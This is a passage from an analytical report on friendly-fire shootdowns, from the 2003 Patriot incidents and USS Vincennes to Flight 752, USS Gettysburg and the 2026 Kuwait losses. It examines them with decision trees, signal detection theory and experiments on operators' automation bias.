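The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a shot and expected to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The decision node he expected after "ready" did not exist in the system.

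Central Command's summary is consistent with this. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News story copied on NBC News Clone, quotes the summary as finding that the centre violated proper procedures when it ordered the battery "to launch status". The Post describes the same step as an order to launch two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate.

The accounts also differ on what caused the radar track. Central Command said the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes there was nothing at that position. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. He thinks the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18 nearby.

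If Hawley is right, the false track did not come from the aircraft, so better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles would not have been enough. The tree would need a third branch for tracks that match no real object. Firing at such a track wastes a missile and can also endanger aircraft, because a missile with its own seeker may lock on to one.

The crew could still have aborted the engagement after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight because he doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen two launches and tried to evade the missiles. His father said in interviews that they destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds, so the crew had equally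 little time to abort.

### A pilot fires on a Patriot radar

Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted his aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. NBC News Clone dates the incident to 24 March and FlightGlobal to 25 March. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system.

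The pilot faced the same choice as a missile crew, except that the unidentified object was a radar on the ground. Being targeted by a radar is a sign of danger and makes holding fire riskier. It is weaker evidence that the radar belongs to the enemy, because Patriot radars also tracked friendly aircraft.

### Two out of 11 engagements

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. Hawley reports that this rate led the commander of the Army's air defence centre to ask for a human-factors study.

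A sample of 11 engagements gives only a rough estimate. If the engagements were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not fully independent, since the crews used the same software and had similar training, and commanders changed the procedures between the two shootdowns.

The 18 per cent is the share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft, not the risk to each friendly flight. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, or one shootdown for every 20,500. This is only a crude measure of the error rate, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

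These errors were rare, but they made up nearly a fifth of the engagements because friendly flights outnumbered the engaged missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at defended areas, and the crews had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 per cent. The 18 per cent therefore reflects the ratio of friendly flights to missiles as well as the quality of the system.

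The total also combines two classes with different records. Of the ten tracks that crews engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate for that class, but the nine successes against ballistic missiles are not evidence that the anti-radiation criteria worked.

The successful engagements count in favour of firing. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. If all nine were kills, firing on all 11 tracks was better than firing on none as long as losing a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But the Army also had options between those two. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado without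 affecting the nine engagements against ballistic missiles.

### Hawley's account of the operators

General Michael Vane, the commander who requested the study, described a Patriot operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He worried about what he saw as a lack of vigilance and an absolute trust in automation. From the summer of 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. It traced the problem to decisions that others had made years before the war.

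The first mistake was to automate functions with little attention to which tasks this left for the operators or whether anyone could perform them. Designers simply expected people to handle whatever the software could not. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the operators' training did not cover the weakness. Crews therefore believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

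After the 1991 war, the Army cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills", which crews passed by completing the routine. Such drills improve speed but give crews few chances to question what the screen shows. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

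A human decision node after the software's label affects the decision tree's results only if the operator might choose differently from the software. An operator who has no other information and has learned to trust the label will always follow it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

This is a case study, so it cannot show how many shootdowns better training would have prevented. Hawley also had a stake in the explanation, because he had warned against automatic mode before the war. But he had given that warning in a 1992 working paper, and a senior specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

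Hawley does not conclude that people should make every decision, because operators who insisted on checking each track could be overwhelmed in a large ballistic missile attack. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the software. The battery that shot down the Tornado, however, lacked a wider air picture, which even a skilled crew could not have obtained.

### The case against a single chain of events

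*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the Tornado case with a method developed by McCarthy's supervisor, Nancy Leveson. She argues that investigators who treat an accident as a chain of failures tend to stop when they find a broken part or an operator's mistake. A system can also be unsafe when every part works as designed. Patriot's criteria, for example, worked as designed and still matched a descending Tornado.

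Leveson's method treats safety as a control problem. The analyst lists the constraints that should prevent an accident, such as "friendly aircraft must be properly identified as friendly", and asks at each level of command who should have enforced them and why enforcement failed.

- The Patriot crew believed that Mode 4 alone would be enough to identify friends.
- Battalion headquarters let the battery operate without Mode 1 codes and did not send it narrower criteria over the voice relay.
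- The British air wing checked only Mode 4 on the ground, and nobody confirmed the Tornado's replies in flight.
- The air command issued approach procedures that ignored the Patriot positions.
- The combined headquarters had inadequate policies for aircraft and missile units operating close together.

McCarthy recommends IFF checks with independently sourced codes whenever an aircraft passes to a new controller, and limits on when a battery may operate autonomously. He worked from the published British and American summaries, so some of his explanations are inferences. For example, he suggests that the battalion may have assumed IFF would still protect friendly aircraft, but he had no testimony from its staff.

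Leveson's critique also applies to decision trees that treat failures as independent. The missing communications equipment deprived the crew of the wider air picture and, in the British board's view, may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. An analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities of those two gaps would greatly underestimate the chance of both occurring. A tree can represent the shared cause if the analyst puts the missing equipment first and makes the later probabilities depend on it.

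A tree for a single engagement is also limited because it takes the crew's options and information as given. It can show that firing had the lower expected loss for a crew that trusted the label, but not why the battery was operating without its communications equipment or who should have prevented that. McCarthy's method addresses those questions but does not estimate how much each remedy would reduce the risk, so a commander with limited money would still need probabilities to choose among them.

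### What changed after 2003

The first change came immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. This moved the decision to people who did not depend on one battery's screen, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to request approval. Hawley believes the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve shots.

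The British changes concerned the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The RAF also planned to fit newer IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for working IFF, safe return corridors and more operator control. The Army revised Patriot's software and tried out a fire coordination centre, which would give those deciding whether to fire a fuller air picture. Hawley reported in 2007 that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test. Ten years later he credited the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong and with teaching crews to query its classifications. But training was not much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests,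 particularly when events departed from the script.

In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Dhruv Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, compares the Tornado case with the loss of an F/A-18 in December 2024 to a missile from USS Gettysburg, a cruiser in the jet's own carrier group. He identifies three problems that remain: unreliable IFF and data links, too little realistic training together, and the separation of airspace control from air defence. His article is one officer's reading of two accidents, so it cannot show how common these problems are today. It does show that newer equipment is not enough to solve them, because the forces in the 2024 case had a more modern form of IFF and a shared data link. Shukla recommends tighter control by higher command whenever IFF or data links are known to be faulty. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had lost its data link but kept its authority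 to fire in self-defence.

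## Vincennes, Flight 752, Gettysburg and Kuwait: errors by crews and commands

In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, software mislabelled aircraft and the crews accepted the labels. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the computer tracked an airliner correctly, but the crew told their captain it was a fighter diving towards them. Later cases involve a misaligned radar, a launch without approval, broken equipment and an ally who fired on three friendly jets. The evidence is very uneven. Investigators reconstructed the Vincennes engagement second by second, while the public record on Kuwait consists of a few official sentences and some press reports.

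### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas in Iran on its way to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and the comments of two senior officers who reviewed it.

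The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civil airfield, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters there a week earlier. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, and Iranian fighters had flown from the same airfield during a sea battle in April. The regional command had ordered its ships to label every track that started in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy".

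Ordinary traffic at Bandar Abbas suggested a different prior, because on a normal day an aircraft taking off there was more likely to be an airliner than a fighter. Fogarty lists ten civil flights scheduled from the airfield that day, under six flight numbers. F-14s had flown one patrol on each of the previous eight days, and in early June pairs of Iranian fighters had flown about two patrols a day. The gun battle made a fighter more likely than usual, but nobody could say by how much.

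After the engagement, the ship sent a report that differed from its own recordings on nearly every point.

| | Ship's report after the engagement | Ship's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at firing | 7,800 feet | About 12,400 feet |
| Vertical movement | Descending | Climbing since take-off |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| IFF Mode 2 (military) | Code 1100 | No reply |
| IFF Mode 3 (civil and military) | Code 6675 | Code 6760 |

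The Mode 2 code had the greatest influence on the crew, because Iranian F-14s used code 1100 and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could reply in Mode 2. Fogarty concluded that the reply came from another aircraft. The operator had aimed his IFF equipment at the airfield when the airliner took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply.

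The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large display in front of the captain. The code appeared only once on the operator's equipment. The petty officer who coordinated track information challenged the aircraft again and received only a Mode 3 reply, but he too became convinced it was an F-14.

### The reports of a descent

In the last minute, the same petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's principal air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking them against the figures on the console in front of him. The captain could not see the error on the large displays because they could not show altitude in real time.

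Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening may unconsciously distort information that does not fit. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, or read out only the range, which others mistook for altitude. If the medical explanation is right, the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 produced the reported descent, so the report was not independent evidence of an F-14.

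The reuse of a track number is another possible source of confusion in the timeline. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then adopted 4131, the number that another ship, USS Sides, had assigned. A British warship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft about 110 nautical miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up that track for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 in the ship's report. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no second aircraft had carried the airliner's new number, but someone could still have asked for the old one.

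### Evidence that fitted an airliner too

Fogarty lists 16 grounds for Captain Will Rogers's decision to fire. Several depended on the F-14 label, such as the weapons that an F-14 could carry. Others would have been almost as likely if the aircraft was an airliner:

- The aircraft was heading for the ship. Vincennes had manoeuvred to within one nautical mile of the centreline of the airway from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, so any flight on that route would have approached it.
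- The aircraft was three to four nautical miles off the centreline. The airway was 20 nautical miles wide, but the ship's display showed it as a single line.
- The aircraft did not answer warnings. A briefing for arriving ships had said that neither Iranian military nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency. The airliner's pilots could have heard warnings on the civil distress frequency, but they were busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

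The aircraft's true speed was also uninformative. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. Signs like these have likelihood ratios near 1, so even a long list of them adds little evidence.

Better evidence was available on Sides, about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes, where operators saw a climbing aircraft with a Mode 3 code. Two of them recalled identifying it as a scheduled airliner and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, it was not emitting fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The timeline records no message from Sides giving Vincennes this assessment.

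An officer on Vincennes stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

### Seven minutes to decide

Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after his ship detected the airliner, and about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell from the desks.

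Rogers had the authority to fire in self-defence, but he also consulted the regional command. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, Vincennes reported an approaching F-14 and proposed to engage it at 20. The commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. His staff did not have time to verify that the aircraft was an F-14, so he relied on the ship's mistaken identification.

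Rogers held fire at 20 nautical miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He waited until the aircraft was about 12 nautical miles away. By then the ship was within range of the air-launched missiles that Iranian fighters could carry, and its own missiles would become less effective once the aircraft came within 10 nautical miles. In the tree, this is a decision to look again while the risk of waiting rises. The second look should have helped, since the aircraft's recorded altitude was still rising, but Rogers received a false report that it was descending.

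### Disputes over the inquiry

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted Fogarty's conclusion that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. They disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude report mattered. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and said that a quick look at the console would have exposed the mistake. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have been decisive. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles.

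This disagreement depends partly on how often the operator would pick up another aircraft's code by mistake. Suppose that, before any sensor evidence, there was one fighter for every two airliners, roughly as in the traffic counts. Suppose also that a fighter would send the Mode 2 code half the time, and that the operator would make this mistake once in 20 attempts. (These values are invented, as are those below.) The likelihood ratio is then 0.525/0.05, or 10.5, and the probability that the aircraft is a fighter rises from 0.33 to 0.84. If the mistake happened only once in 1,000 attempts, the probability would rise to 0.996.

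Now suppose that 95 per cent of airliners and 40 per cent of attacking fighters would be climbing at that point.

| Altitude evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft is climbing | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Crew disregards altitude | 1 | 0.84 |
| Aircraft is descending | 12 | 0.98 |

With an engagement threshold of 0.90, the captain should hold fire if the aircraft is climbing and shoot if it is descending. With a threshold of 0.50, which applies if destroying an airliner is only as bad as letting an attacker through, he should shoot in all three cases. Crowe's view is therefore consistent with a low threshold and Crist's with a higher one, though neither officer stated a threshold.

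The example also treats every fighter as hostile, but many Iranian fighters flew near American ships without attacking them. Counting these flights lowers *C_H*, the average harm from letting a fighter through, and so raises the threshold. The captain of Sides reasoned similarly when he considered the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

Fogarty wrote that Iran had to share responsibility because it let an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility, arguing that its gunboats had started the fight. Yet Fogarty also found that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the battle. The rules of engagement allowed this only in pursuit of a force that still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly, and relied partly on Rogers's own statement that the boats had turned towards his ships.

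The inquiry was not independent of the command it examined. Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and Crist commanded the forces in the Gulf. Fogarty also lacked evidence only Iran could supply, including the flight recorders and the wreckage. His report is still unusually useful to critics because it prints the recorded data beside the crew's recollections. Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Crist said he would correct the order to label every track from Iran "assumed enemy".

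### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

An Iranian air defence unit shot down Flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after the Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences expected retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force then said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

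According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the crew had moved the mobile missile unit and had not properly realigned its radar with north. The displayed directions were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner leaving the airport to the south-east of the unit appeared to be a target approaching from the south-west.

This error shifted the aircraft's apparent bearing and course by about the same angle, so a suspicious position and a suspicious course were not independent signs of an attack.

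The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but his message did not get through. Under the procedures the Iranian authority described, he was not allowed to fire without approval. He fired anyway, and launched a second missile when the aircraft kept flying. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, by contrast, had permission to fire in self-defence.

In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that senior officials had ordered the attack or planned it in advance. The team thought the operator had probably acted on his own, but it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions in which he acted, including the decision to leave the airspace open to airliners. Canada's Transportation Safety Board complained that the Iranian report described the errors without explaining why they occurred.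 For example, a misaligned radar accounts for the operator's false picture but doesn't explain why nobody checked the alignment or why one person could launch a missile without approval.

### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both aviators ejected and survived. According to Central Command's first statement, reproduced in Shafaq News' *US Navy F/A-18 downed in "friendly fire" amid airstrikes on Houthi targets*, American forces shot down several drones and an anti-ship cruise missile during the same operation, all launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The crew might therefore have expected an attack.

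Gettysburg was escorting an aircraft carrier, and American jets were taking part in strikes that night. The crew therefore had to expect friendly aircraft near the ship as well as enemy missiles. The carrier group had entered the region only a week earlier.

The Navy published its command investigation a year later. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), the investigators judged the shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed both a rapid series of mistakes in the final minutes and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

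Gettysburg also narrowly missed a second F/A-18, so the loss of one aircraft and no lives understates how dangerous the decision was. Suppose a crew fires one missile at each of two friendly jets, and each missile has an independent kill probability of 0.7. The crew will destroy both jets with probability 0.49, exactly one with probability 0.42 and neither with probability 0.09. An assessment of the decision should use the expected loss of 1.4 aircraft, even if one jet escapes.

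Equipment failure also weakens the evidence from a missing IFF reply. In Ralston's hypothetical figures, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the ship's own interrogator is out of action half the time, the ship will receive no reply from 70 per cent of friends and 95 per cent of hostiles, and the ratio drops to 1.36. A crew that knows the interrogator is out of action should give a missing reply no weight. The danger is greatest when the equipment is unreliable and the crew still treats a missing reply as normal evidence.

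### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* quotes Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation.

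"Air defences" suggested a missile battery on the ground, but later press reports pointed to a fighter. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* (Ryan) cites unnamed sources who say that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles. Central Command declined to comment. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service counted all three jets as losses to friendly fire. This supports the friendly-fire classification but does not identify who fired.

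The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a possible reason for the mistake from the Wall Street Journal. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar showed jets flying towards them. A recent attack is a reason to raise the prior probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, but American jets were also using Kuwaiti airspace. The account omits what the pilot knew about those jets, whether anyone queried them by IFF and who authorised the shots.

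If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the losses probably had a common cause, because a pilot who has decided that one aircraft in a group is hostile is likely to think the same of the others. Counting the losses as three independent errors would then exaggerate how often pilots misidentify aircraft, although the single error led to the loss of three jets.

The crews' survival made the outcome less severe, but it does not make the decision to fire any better. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that one of the pilots was flying over Iran about a month later when a surface-to-air missile hit his aircraft. The average loss from destroying a friendly fighter, *C_F*, should account for the chance that its crew will survive and return to duty, and for the chance that they won't, which the Kuwaiti forces could not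 rule out when they fired.

A further American loss may belong with these cases. American forces rescued an F-16 pilot who ejected near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* quotes Central Command as saying the cause was under investigation. Iran's military claimed that another F-16 had shot the jet down. The New York Times, relayed by Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026), reported that investigators were considering friendly fire. None of this is an official finding, so the case should not yet count as fratricide.

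### Failures inside and outside the tree

A decision tree can represent a wrong prior or a misread sensor, but it usually leaves out the organisational causes of the error, as in the Patriot cases.

| Case | Errors the tree can represent | Failures it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Too much weight on an expected attack; another aircraft's IFF code; false reports of a descent | Assessment on Sides not shared; no altitude on the large displays |
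| Flight 752 | Airliner's position and course misread | Radar not realigned; message not delivered; launch without approval; airspace left open |
| Gettysburg | Friendly jets mistaken for enemies | Rushed training; failed equipment |
| Kuwait | Friendly jets mistaken for enemies | Not publicly established |

The basic tree assumes that the person at the decision node receives the available evidence. On 3 July 1988, the most useful evidence was on another ship and on consoles that Rogers was not watching. An analyst who entered everything the American force knew would calculate a lower probability of "hostile" than the one Rogers acted on. The analyst has to use the evidence that reached Rogers to reproduce his decision, and compare it with what the force knew to find out how to prevent such a decision.

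The tree also assumes that people follow the rules about who may fire. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator has misidentified an airliner and must ask a headquarters for approval to fire. One call in five fails, and the headquarters catches nine in ten mistakes when the call gets through. If the operator always holds fire when the call fails, 8 per cent of these misidentifications end in a launch. If he fires after half of the failed calls, the figure rises to 18 per cent, and more than half of the launches happen without approval. In this example, a model that left out disobedience would predict fewer than half of the mistaken launches.

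Some failures can move from the right-hand column to the left once someone has thought of them. After Flight 752, an analyst could add the chance of a misaligned radar to the sensor's error rates. Doing so earlier would have required knowing that crews sometimes moved a unit without realigning it, which maintenance records and exercises are more likely to reveal than the sensor's specifications.

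### The missing record of correct decisions to hold

All these cases are known because a crew fired at the wrong aircraft. If the crew had held fire, probably nobody would have opened an inquiry. Investigators sometimes examine a failure to fire, but usually after an attack has got through. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the US military responded by making clear to commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Rogers had the Stark in mind when he fired on the airliner fourteen months later.

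The U.S. Department of Defense report includes rare data on encounters in which crews didn't fire. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The report gives these totals in a few lines, while its account of the flight that was shot down takes up many pages. It doesn't describe what each crew saw in the other encounters, how close it came to firing or why it didn't fire.

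A challenge can be dangerous even if no one fires. On 8 June 1988 USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested.

It is hard to tell which features of an accident caused it without comparing it with cases in which crews held fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators examine ten shootdowns of friendly aircraft and find that a data link had failed in eight. To judge whether the failure was a major cause, they also need to know how often the link failed when crews held fire.

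| Link failures among 1,000 encounters in which crews held fire | Share ending in a shootdown when the link failed | Share ending in a shootdown when it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The ten accident reports would be identical in both rows. In the first row, links fail so often that nothing about the risk can be inferred from the failures in the reports. In the second, the risk is more than 30 times as high when a link fails.

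Claims about stress and expectation have the same problem. The crews who shot down Flights 655 and 752 expected an attack, but so did many crews who identified an aircraft correctly and let it pass. The accident reports can show how an expectation led to a particular mistake, but not how often crews with the same expectation make it.

Forces could collect some of the missing data without waiting for another accident. A naval laboratory used the tapes from Vincennes to reconstruct the aircraft's altitude, the IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses. A navy could analyse a random sample of recordings from encounters in which ships challenged an aircraft and then held fire, and count how often crews misread an altitude, attached a reply to the wrong track or lost a data link, including when another check prevented a shot.

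## How operators decide and what their approval can catch

Experiments can measure error rates that accident inquiries cannot, because the researcher knows the true identity of every target and can count both kinds of error.

### Telling friend from enemy, and readiness to fire

Operators may make different mistakes because they differ in how well they tell friends from enemies or in how much evidence they need before firing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, measures the two separately.

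In the theory, each target gives the operator an impression of hostility that falls on a scale. Hostile targets give stronger impressions on average than other targets, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the point on the scale above which the operator fires. It is zero midway between the averages, and a positive value means the operator needs stronger evidence.

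Researchers calculate both from *H*, the share of hostiles that the operator fires at, and *F*, the share of friends:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

| Sensitivity | Criterion | Hostiles fired at | Friends fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
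| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

*Calculated from the theory, with normal distributions of equal spread.*

In the first three rows, the operator is equally good at telling hostiles from friends, and an order to be more careful would only move the operator from one of these rows to another. To fire at more hostiles and fewer friends, as in the last row, the operator needs a clearer view, better training or more evidence.

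If missiles are free and always hit, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c* = ln[(P(friend)/P(hostile)) × (*C_F*/*C_H*)] / *d*′

If there are nine friends for every hostile and the cost ratio is 9, the expression in square brackets equals 81, which is Ralston's threshold for the label "hostile". An operator with a sensitivity of 2 should then fire at only 12 per cent of hostiles and 0.07 per cent of friends. These rates are close to those of Ralston's four hypothetical sensors.

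### The Canadian infantry experiments

*Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), a study for Canada's defence research agency, measured both quantities in a simulated infantry task. Thirty participants, including staff and students, played a soldier at a fixed post in a modified video game. Each saw ten blocks of 20 figures, half of them enemies, and had to shoot only the enemies. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. In eight of the blocks, two of the friends or two of the enemies had one of the other side's features.

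On average, participants shot at more than 80 per cent of enemies in every block, but also at 15 to 25 per cent of friends. An enemy rate of 85 per cent and a friend rate of 20 per cent, for example, give a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of about −0.1. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, that criterion would be best only if killing a friend were slightly less bad than letting an enemy go. Nobody could die in the game, so the error rates are weak evidence about soldiers in combat.

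The misleading features did not significantly change sensitivity, but the criterion, *c*, varied slightly between blocks. Bryant and Smith conclude that people became more cautious when some friends looked like enemies. However, they read a positive *c* as a tendency to shoot, when under their own formula it means a tendency not to shoot. With the sign corrected, participants shot slightly more readily in most of those blocks.

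Even the corrected result may not reflect a change in caution. Someone who always shoots at olive uniforms will shoot more friends when two of them wear olive, so the calculated criterion will fall even though the person's rule has not changed. The criterion in later blocks did not differ significantly from that in the first, and everyone completed the blocks in the same order.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises another experiment, in which expectation had a clearer effect. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village in four blocks of 12 encounters, and the researchers varied whether the instructions warned of a general threat. After a warning, the reservists reported more hostiles but were not significantly better at recognising the real ones. They also misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile, although the evidence for this increase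 was weak.

Bryant explains such effects with a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for action. A warning raises the starting level, so the soldier needs less evidence to act. Raising the prior in Bayes' rule has the same effect, and the adjustment is correct if there really are more enemies. If the warning is false, it increases the risk to friendly forces without helping the soldier tell them from enemies.

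### Machine advice on aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment with a task closer to air defence. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. In most trials, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

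They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey. Horowitz and Kahn had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries for that survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The main comparison covers only trials with the easier aircraft and wrong advice from the algorithm. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of these trials and the survey group in 18.2 per cent.

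Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, barely above guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The rates also seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they do not show how often advice overturned a correct judgement.

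The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but this description made no significant difference in the comparison group. The "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets' response, which would be sensible if testing meant greater accuracy, was not justified here. A reassuring description can therefore shift an operator's criterion without improving the operator's evidence.

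A force would also be unlikely to put into service a machine whose advice is right only half the time. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. An air defence crew can face a similar sequence when a system that has worked well fails, although judging a radar track is a different skill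 from reading a mammogram.

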